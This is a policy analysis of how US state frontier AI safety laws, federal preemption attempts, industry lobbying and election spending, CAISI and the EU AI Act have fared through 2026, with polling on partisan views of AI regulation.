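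In October 2026, Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of all three state laws. It would require frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports at the federal level. Business Today reported that the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if the danger was imminent and on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic.

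In June Anthropic had said that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Whether Anthropic's draft bill broke that promise depends on whether it counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already are, and that Anthropic's business interests had taken priority.

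Cimino defended the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints and criticises. Cimino said preemption should be narrow and Congress should get a generally stronger national policy in exchange. He still favoured common federal standards for incident reporting and public disclosure of testing, but promised to revise the text to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. On that account, Anthropic would give up the states' incident reporting rules before their role in evaluation.

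So both companies might oppose a bill that abolished safety duties altogether, particularly if it let competitors stop testing. But neither is likely to insist that the duties remain in state law, so the state laws are still vulnerable to preemption.

### The case that companies have captured the rules

Wei and colleagues call a policy a case of regulatory capture only if industry influenced policymakers and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. They held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect market competition.

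The experts' most common concern, raised in 15 of the interviews, was agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Anthropic published a voluntary safety policy in 2023, and some experts feared that documents like it would set the agenda for regulation. Two years later California began to require a "frontier AI framework", in which the developer chooses its own limits.

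The main reply is that industry can influence policy without capturing it. Wei and colleagues say that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful, because companies have information that officials need. Most of their interviewees didn't think that American AI policy was captured at the time, although none of the three state laws existed yet. A law that turns a voluntary practice such as model testing into a duty can serve the public even if companies suggested it, because it requires developers that had never tested their models to start and prevents the others from quietly stopping.

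The evidence of industry capture differs between New York and Illinois. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required an audit, but NYU Stern reports that the requirement disappeared after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. New York dropped a stronger rule that it could have passed, which is what capture would look like. Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement in SB 315 although several trade groups fought it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, described the bill as what legislators thought was politically achievable. If he is right, the realistic alternative was a weaker law or none.

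Capture could even help a law survive, since companies have little reason to attack rules they can easily accept. Iwry asked whether these modest laws would lead to stronger ones or become locked in as the long-term norm. Advocates want stronger laws. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape SB 315, has already called for outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release, not only whether its developer kept to its framework. OpenAI's response to Massachusetts suggests that a company may defend an existing law partly to prevent a stronger one.

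### The opponents a law creates

Patashnik's book *Countermobilization* examines why some policies provoke a backlash and others don't. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of the book, a sustained backlash occurs only when people believe they will lose something substantial because of the policy, have the resources to organise, and have places in the political system to fight it. Patashnik collected reports of backlash in The New York Times from 1960 to 2019 and found that episodes had become more common since the 1970s, partly because the parties had moved further apart.

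Opponents of AI safety laws have the resources and opportunities to keep fighting them. NetChoice asked an Illinois House committee to remove the audit requirement from a bill. When the legislature passed the bill with the audit anyway, NetChoice asked Governor Pritzker to veto it. He signed it, but opponents can still go to Congress, the courts or the next governor.

Their motive is less obvious because the present laws cost so little. Some of the largest donors opposing the laws are investors, not frontier developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI companies such as the coding-tool maker Cursor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its founders probably worry less about what SB 53 costs now than about the laws that might follow it. Defeating the sponsor of one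 safety law could discourage legislators in other states from writing others.

SoRelle doubts that "backlash" is the right word for this sort of conflict. Companies that lobby to avoid losing money are doing what political scientists have long expected of them, and she suggests keeping the term for people who react to a loss of status. The distinction matters because a trade group has permanent staff and will keep lobbying against the same clause, while an angry public can lose interest. But the trade group may also settle for a narrower audit or a later deadline.

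*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes the early years of a technology as a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's growing political power. Policymakers need time to learn what harm the technology does, mostly by watching people use it. By the time they know which rules they need, companies may be strong enough to block them. The argument is theoretical and the paper has no data of its own, but it gives a reason to worry about the present laws even if they meet little resistance at first.

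According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and where its supporters live. AI companies have plenty of money but little public sympathy. In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Callander also expects the first successful companies to use their influence against later ones by lobbying for standards that suit their own technology. He argues that policymakers are better off if companies compete in politics as well as in the market, because a divided industry is less able to overwhelm policymakers and its members reveal more of what they know. The AI industry was divided in 2026, with Anthropic funding one side of the election campaign and OpenAI's president funding the other. That division protects the state laws,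 but much of the protection would disappear if the two sides agreed on a federal bill.

### What the rival AI committees spent in 2026

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future supported candidates who wanted a single national approach with light regulation, and Public First supported candidates who wanted stricter oversight. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, opposes state regulation and has urged Congress to preempt it. The totals below come from NDTV Profit, and the Public First figure is the group's own.

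| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The win rates, 85% and 59%, make Leading the Future look much more successful than it was, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much safe seats can distort a win rate. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political committee, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

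Both AI networks concentrated on primaries and largely stayed out of the general election, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*. Advertising can make more difference in primaries because fewer people vote and many candidates are little known. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

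The most important contest for the safety laws was a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June, which Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Legislators elsewhere could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law will attract well-funded opposition. But Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so money alone can't explain the result.

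The attack also hurt the attackers. It energised safety advocates and led to the objections from OpenAI employees that stopped Brockman's second gift. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor that Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the network in October. In November Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First. So did Manny Rutinel, who had written a broad AI law in Colorado and made support for such laws central to his campaign.

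Leading the Future's worst general election result was in South Carolina. Committees linked to it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but Donalds then publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

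None of this proves that voters chose candidates because of AI policy. Democrats did well across the country, which helped Wiener and Rutinel and hurt Graham regardless of their positions on audits. Leading the Future's advertisements often didn't mention AI and focused instead on subjects such as immigration. But the results do show that candidates could oppose the industry's donors and still win in 2026.

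Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028. Its money may be more useful for stopping new laws in Congress than for repealing old ones, since bills are easier to block than to pass. Repeal is easier in state legislatures, where campaigns also cost less. By February 2026, Meta had announced plans to put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into another for state races nationwide.

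### Can the public defend a law it rarely sees?

The public has the most to gain from preventing a catastrophe but the least reason to notice when the rules change. It has been active on other AI issues, though. In 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict the construction of data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Residents could see the buildings, worried about their electricity bills and already knew their neighbours. Candidates in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin won after campaigning on the same complaints.

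Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, argued after the election that members of Congress would fear voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money. That may hold for a widely covered vote, such as one on whether AI companies should face any safety rules. It is less likely to hold for an amendment to a revenue threshold, which would not affect electricity bills. Voters who oppose data centres might join a campaign against such an amendment, but only if someone told them about it.

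Advocacy groups defend AI safety laws, and they have more money than public-interest groups usually do. Secure AI helped draft the Illinois law. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller network that wants stronger safeguards, spent more than $1 million in 2026 against two candidates, both of whom lost, and says it will oppose others whom the industry supports. Public First is by far the richest. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that its political committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. If Anthropic decided to accept a federal law in place of the state ones, advocates who disagreed would have to oppose their largest donor.

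## Have AI safety rules survived the attacks made on them so far?

Congress has rejected every attempt to override state AI laws, and none of the three state frontier laws has been repealed. The rules that were revoked or cut back had opponents who could act without Congress. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his own authority, and Democratic governors in New York and Colorado got their legislatures to rewrite AI laws before companies had to comply with them. The people who defeated preemption were mostly protecting children, musicians and the powers of state government, and few of them had a stake in a frontier safety law.

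### The Biden order and the institute that outlived it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Revoking an executive order doesn't require a vote in Congress, so the order's supporters had no opportunity to block the move.

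The revocation removed the federal duty to report safety tests. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to require quarterly reports, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office. The order's method for choosing which models to cover lasted longer. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in state bills to it, and all three state laws use the same figure.

The AI Safety Institute survived too, under a new name. Biden's administration had set it up in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to assess the risks of advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, it stayed in NIST and kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological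 and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements. Its new priorities were promoting American competitiveness, finding hidden flaws in foreign models, and opposing what the administration saw as excessive regulation abroad.

CAISI became more important in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review, but the order that Trump signed in June only invited them to do so. Around the same time, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Alarm about a new model seems to have strengthened the centre more than any lobby did. It helped that CAISI already existed and had experience testing models, a modest example of the state capacity that feedback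 theorists describe.

Two CAISI directors have since left. Collin Burns lost the job within days of starting in April, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities.

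By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

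The centre has defenders. OpenAI, which has let the centre test its models, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Members of Congress asked in August why the centre's reports had stopped, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to establish it by statute. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have done that and given it $300 million over three years, as Broadband Breakfast reported. Without such a statute, a future commerce secretary could change the centre's mission again or close it.

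### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

State laws were the next target. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, then rewrote it as a condition on federal money for broadband, which helped it pass the Senate's test for budget provisions. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said states that enforced their AI laws still risked losing money from a $42 billion programme under the new wording. Supporters of the ban argued that differing state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China.

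The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress among the moratorium's opponents. NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, joined a protest letter on behalf of states, counties and cities. Republican state legislators also objected. Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had spent five years at Google, called ten years "a lifetime in technology" in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

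These opponents were seldom defending rules against catastrophic risk. In their letter to congressional leaders, the Republican governors (2025) said they wanted to keep Arkansas's rules on copyright, on using people's likenesses without consent and on sexually explicit AI images, and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when people are dealing with an AI. They also objected that Congress would take away states' power to protect their citizens. No state yet had a frontier safety law for them to defend. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that month, but the governor hadn't signed it, and SB 53 didn't become law until three months later.

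Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the outcome. The country music industry had championed her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of an artist's voice. Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and artists. Critics still expected the text to block any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A group of parents whose children had died after online harms also urged senators to reject the ban.

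Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. Blackburn and Cantwell proposed removing the provision entirely, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 before dawn on 1 July 2025. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The only vote against came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill.

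The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban greatly overstates its commitment to state regulation. Hours earlier the ban had seemed likely to survive in some form, and Cruz believed the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Once the compromise collapsed, Republicans had little reason to vote for a ban that was going to fail. They were also in a hurry to finish a bill that later passed 51 to 50, on the vice-president's vote, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* recounts. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the ban would have exempted child safety and music laws, but probably not a frontier safety law.

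### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 the White House tried again to preempt state AI rules, through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republican governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida criticised the plan (Justin, *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*). Democrats objected too, in a letter from Matsui (2025) and other members of Congress to the leaders of both chambers. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so Democrats could block it. Congress passed the bill in December without preemption.

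This was the first attempt to threaten a frontier safety law, since SB 53 had been enacted by then. But the three Republican governors led states that had no such law, and they based their case on the right of states to regulate.

Trump then acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Besides creating the Justice Department task force, the order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to the broadband programme's money for purposes other than building networks. The order also asked two independent regulators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission, to look for conflicts between state laws and their own powers.

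Most of these threats have advanced slowly. In May 2026 National Law Review found that the Commerce Department's review and the work of both regulators had stalled. In June *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) found no sign that the administration had withheld any money. The FTC voted on 1 July to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrides rules like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the communications regulator's effort. The Justice Department is known to have challenged only one state AI law in court, Colorado's.

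White House pressure has been more effective against bills than against enacted laws. Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill modelled on the California and New York acts after the White House sent legislators there a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed". In Florida, the House speaker cited Trump's position when the chamber declined to take up DeSantis's proposals on chatbots. Yet legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the Utah bill in the coming session.

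### A narrower target

The White House seems to have learned from the moratorium. In March 2026 it sent Congress a plan for a national AI law (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Under the plan, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and could decide where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which is what the frontier safety laws do.

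The exemptions match the concerns of many people who fought the ban in 2025. Blackburn called the plan a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Republican leaders also hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, which would have given child safety groups a reason to accept preemption. The coalition that had protected state laws in general could have split, leaving the frontier laws with far fewer supporters.

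No such bill has passed. After the November elections, the leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, began to change so that it would leave stronger state laws in force.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act met its most effective opposition in New York itself. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. New York governors often use this period to bargain, agreeing to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session. Hochul made such a deal, and the legislature passed the promised amendments in March 2026.

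*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes the bill's main terms after the June vote. The later act kept the bill's subject and 72-hour deadline but changed much of the rest.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of severe harm | No ban on release |
| Who is covered | Developers that have spent at least $100 million training models | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue |
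| Casualties that count as severe harm | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat |
| Dedicated state office | None | One in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |

The most important loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. It was the only part of the bill that could have stopped a release that the company's own framework allowed. The penalties also fell by 90%. But the lower casualty threshold extended the law to more accidents, and the new office provided staff and a source of funding to carry it out.

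Newsom made Hochul's bargaining easier by signing California's SB 53 while the RAISE Act was waiting on her desk. She could offer legislators a template that large developers already had to follow. SB 53 was itself weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for severe harms and required them to be able to shut their models down completely. In both states, the strictest duties were dropped before any company had to comply with them.

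The RAISE Act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, got a law passed. But nobody had yet audited a developer, filed an incident report or run an office under it, so the sponsors could not call on people who did such work for support.

### Colorado's law changed before it began

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It did not address catastrophic risk, but it matters here because it was the first broad state AI law and its opponents had two years to attack it before it took effect.

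Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act while asking for changes. A lawyer recalled in Andrews's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* that some critics had at first called the bill too friendly to business, but that startups and venture capital firms soon began to argue it would hurt innovation. An attempt to amend the law failed in spring 2025, partly because the companies that build AI systems and those that use them couldn't agree on who should be responsible for harm.

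Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August. The bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, announced a deal that collapsed within a day or so. According to Denver7's *Colorado's special session comes to dramatic end with collapse of AI deal*, Rodriguez said that business, consumer groups, labour and educators had agreed, but that large technology companies rejected the liability the deal would place on them. Legislators instead postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, by 48 votes to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that all but two of the votes against came from Democrats who opposed the delay, and they were a minority of the party that had passed the law.

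Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. Its request was the first federal move to strike down a state AI law under Trump's order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the judge approved the pause without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the parties already expected a replacement from a group that Polis had convened. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but the governor and the industry had wanted a rewrite from the beginning.

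The House passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements that were removed, including the duty of reasonable care, yearly impact assessments, a risk management programme, and the duty to tell the attorney general about discrimination. Companies must now tell people when AI will play a real part in a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the AI's role within 30 days and offer a way to correct wrong data and a review by a human where that is commercially reasonable. Rodriguez called it a result that "nobody's thrilled with, but everyone can live with" (Wilson, *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year*).

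Even the replacement law may not be enforceable when its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, because the pause in enforcement also covers it. After the attorney general adopts the detailed rules, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law, and the state can't penalise any violation that occurs before the 15th day after the court decides. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 1 January, xAI would have until 29 January to file, and the state would have to wait for the court's decision.

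### Europe postpones part of its AI Act

The European Union's changes to its AI Act show that a law can weaken without Trump or American party politics. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and most of its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to follow in August 2026.

In July 2025 executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. That November the European Commission, which had written the Act's first draft, proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. It argued that companies couldn't prepare because the technical standards they needed were late. Digital rights groups objected that the delay would leave people without protection and invite further cuts. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and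 the member states agreed to move the deadline to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

The delay did not affect the rules most like SB 53. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models still have to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, on the original timetable. Only a few companies have to follow those rules, and most of them had already signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of businesses, many of which had done little to prepare, so many more companies stood to gain from a delay.

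### Did any rule create its own defenders?

The best evidence that AI laws have created defenders comes from Republican states. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported that many had passed AI laws by June 2025 and didn't want Congress to override them. Signing a law against sexual deepfakes, for example, gave a governor something to lose from preemption. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adopting different laws.

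This feedback effect is real but limited. It turned state officials into defenders of state lawmaking, which helped frontier safety laws even though those laws hadn't generated the support. The existing laws also didn't create the most effective private groups. Nashville's music industry campaigned for the ELVIS Act before the act could benefit it. In Colorado, the groups that resisted delay included Consumer Reports and the state branch of the AFL-CIO union federation, both far older than the law.

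Colorado also offers a small test of whether companies that prepare for a rule will defend it. The 2024 act would have given a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and fixed the problems they found. Jones Walker's advice to clients suggests that some had built programmes to qualify for this defence, which the rewrite made worthless. Yet the business groups prominent in the fight asked for delay or lighter duties. Companies may have decided that, with the money already spent, a lighter law would still save them more.

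CAISI comes closer to creating a constituency, since OpenAI, which works with it, asked for the centre to get more support. But that request didn't stop the centre from losing its directors or its public reports. Trump's officials had also kept it in 2025 for their own purposes, such as examining Chinese models.

No frontier safety rule has yet owed its survival to a constituency it created. This is only weak evidence against policy feedback, because the rules have had almost no time to create constituencies. New York and Colorado rewrote their laws before anyone could benefit from them, and Illinois's audits have yet to begin. The attacks on SB 53 have come from Washington, D.C., and the senators and governors who stopped them were mostly defending something other than SB 53.

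## Do both parties support AI safety regulation?

Most Republican and most Democratic voters want the government to regulate AI, and they give similar answers when pollsters describe a specific safety rule. Their representatives disagree more. Republican state legislators have voted for reporting requirements and, in Illinois, for outside audits, but few Republicans in Congress have backed the stronger federal bills that are pending. The parties disagree more about how much power the government should have over the companies that build AI than about whether AI is dangerous.

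### Why two surveys found different party gaps

The two parties agreed most closely in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Offered a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points.

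The wording made the standards attractive by naming the dangers they would guard against, such as people using AI to make bioweapons, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. In another part of the survey, support for a ban on local data centres depended heavily on the alternative. When the only other choice was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban data centres from their area. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the other choice came with safety rules.

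The institute calls the party differences "negligible", but its sample can't establish that. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and only about 339 were Republicans. If weighting affects Republicans as much as the full sample, each Republican figure has a margin of error of about seven points. A five-point gap could easily be chance, and a real gap of that size could go unnoticed.

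The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a sounder sample of 1,330 adult citizens from a randomly recruited panel. In February and March, it asked them whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said "too little". Majorities in both parties gave that answer, but the parties were 24 points apart.

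| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% |
| Support mandatory safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% |
| Support whistleblower protections (AI Policy Institute) | 68% | 70% |
| Would bar states from regulating AI (AI Policy Institute) | 16% | 20% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% |
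| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Donald Trump (Annenberg) | 73% | 8% |

The gap between the parties grows as the questions move from rules to the people in charge. Annenberg asked people to judge a Republican-run government, and a Republican who wants safety tests might still be reluctant to say that Trump has done too little. Among Republicans, 39% said the government had done about the right amount, and only 7% said it had done too much. The timing may also matter, because Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, between the two surveys.

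Even the 65-point gap on Harris and Trump over AI was the smallest of the issues Annenberg tested this way, compared with 75 points on the economy. In each party, 22% of people thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, so many voters don't yet see a difference between the parties.

Neither survey measures support for most of what the state frontier laws require. The AI Policy Institute breaks down support for 15 measures by party, and the closest match is whistleblower protection. The 15 don't include incident reporting or third-party audits. Mandatory testing before release would go further than any of the three state laws.

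The poll results also give the state laws little protection from preemption. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, half of voters would let states regulate AI only until Congress passes its own law, 20% would let states set their own rules regardless, and 16% would bar states from regulating it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of respondents think the federal government should take the lead and 15% think the states should, with the rest unsure. Voters who want AI regulated may be content to see a federal law replace SB 53.

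An international experiment suggests that AI regulation doesn't yet divide people along left-right lines. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was no different on the left than on the right, but it was stronger among people who thought AI was risky. However, the ideology result pools all seven countries, only 2,012 of the respondents were American, and people on the right aren't necessarily loyal to the Republican Party.

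### Why opinions of AI companies have split

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in their views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known firms, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). The gap has also grown in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, first included in 2026, had a gap of only one point, even though Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

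People can disagree about an AI company and still agree on safety rules. A Republican who thinks well of OpenAI and a Democrat who dislikes it can both favour mandatory tests for its models, just as many people admire an aircraft manufacturer and still want its planes inspected.

Partisan feelings about AI companies may affect opinions on safety regulation. If OpenAI campaigned against a safety law, Republicans who had come to trust the company might believe its objections, while Democrats might support the law partly because OpenAI opposed it. A politician who wanted to make AI safety a party issue could start by appealing to these feelings.

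### How AI bills became partisan in the states

State legislators started regulating AI when few of them knew what position their party was expected to take. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied the years 2019 to 2022 using a survey and four case studies. They emailed the survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 (about 2%) replied, none of them from California or Texas.

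Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Neither answer varied much by party, but the parties differed over methods. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's expertise in AI.

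The survey's evidence of disagreement between the parties is more reliable than its evidence of agreement. Only about 43 Democrats replied, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate party difference, but a 31-point difference is much harder to attribute to chance. The legislators who answered an email about AI were also probably more interested in the subject than the thousands who ignored it.

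In the case studies, Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that turn an AI bill into a party fight: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who joins the debate, and which existing policy area the bill becomes tied to. For instance, a bill about hiring software can become a bill about racial discrimination, where legislators already know their party's position.

In Illinois, rules on AI in hiring lost some Republican support between 2019 and 2021, as the subject changed from privacy to race. In 2019 the state required employers that use AI to assess video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. Both parties supported the bill, and one Republican called it a good personal protection measure. In 2021 legislators considered an amendment requiring employers that rely entirely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity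 of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment had no means of enforcement, and a legislator described it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Some members thought that even a reporting duty was too much for small businesses.

Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, which required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results, passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major exemptions, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

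A year later, Colorado passed a stricter AI law with some Republican votes. The law paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools while a working group developed a policy. Six academics supported the restrictions, and the police chiefs' association also wanted a pause. Only two witnesses opposed the restrictions, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. So how strict a bill is doesn't alone decide whether it becomes partisan. Republicans heard from a united insurance industry in 2021, but in 2022 they heard from users who were divided and a developer that was inexperienced.

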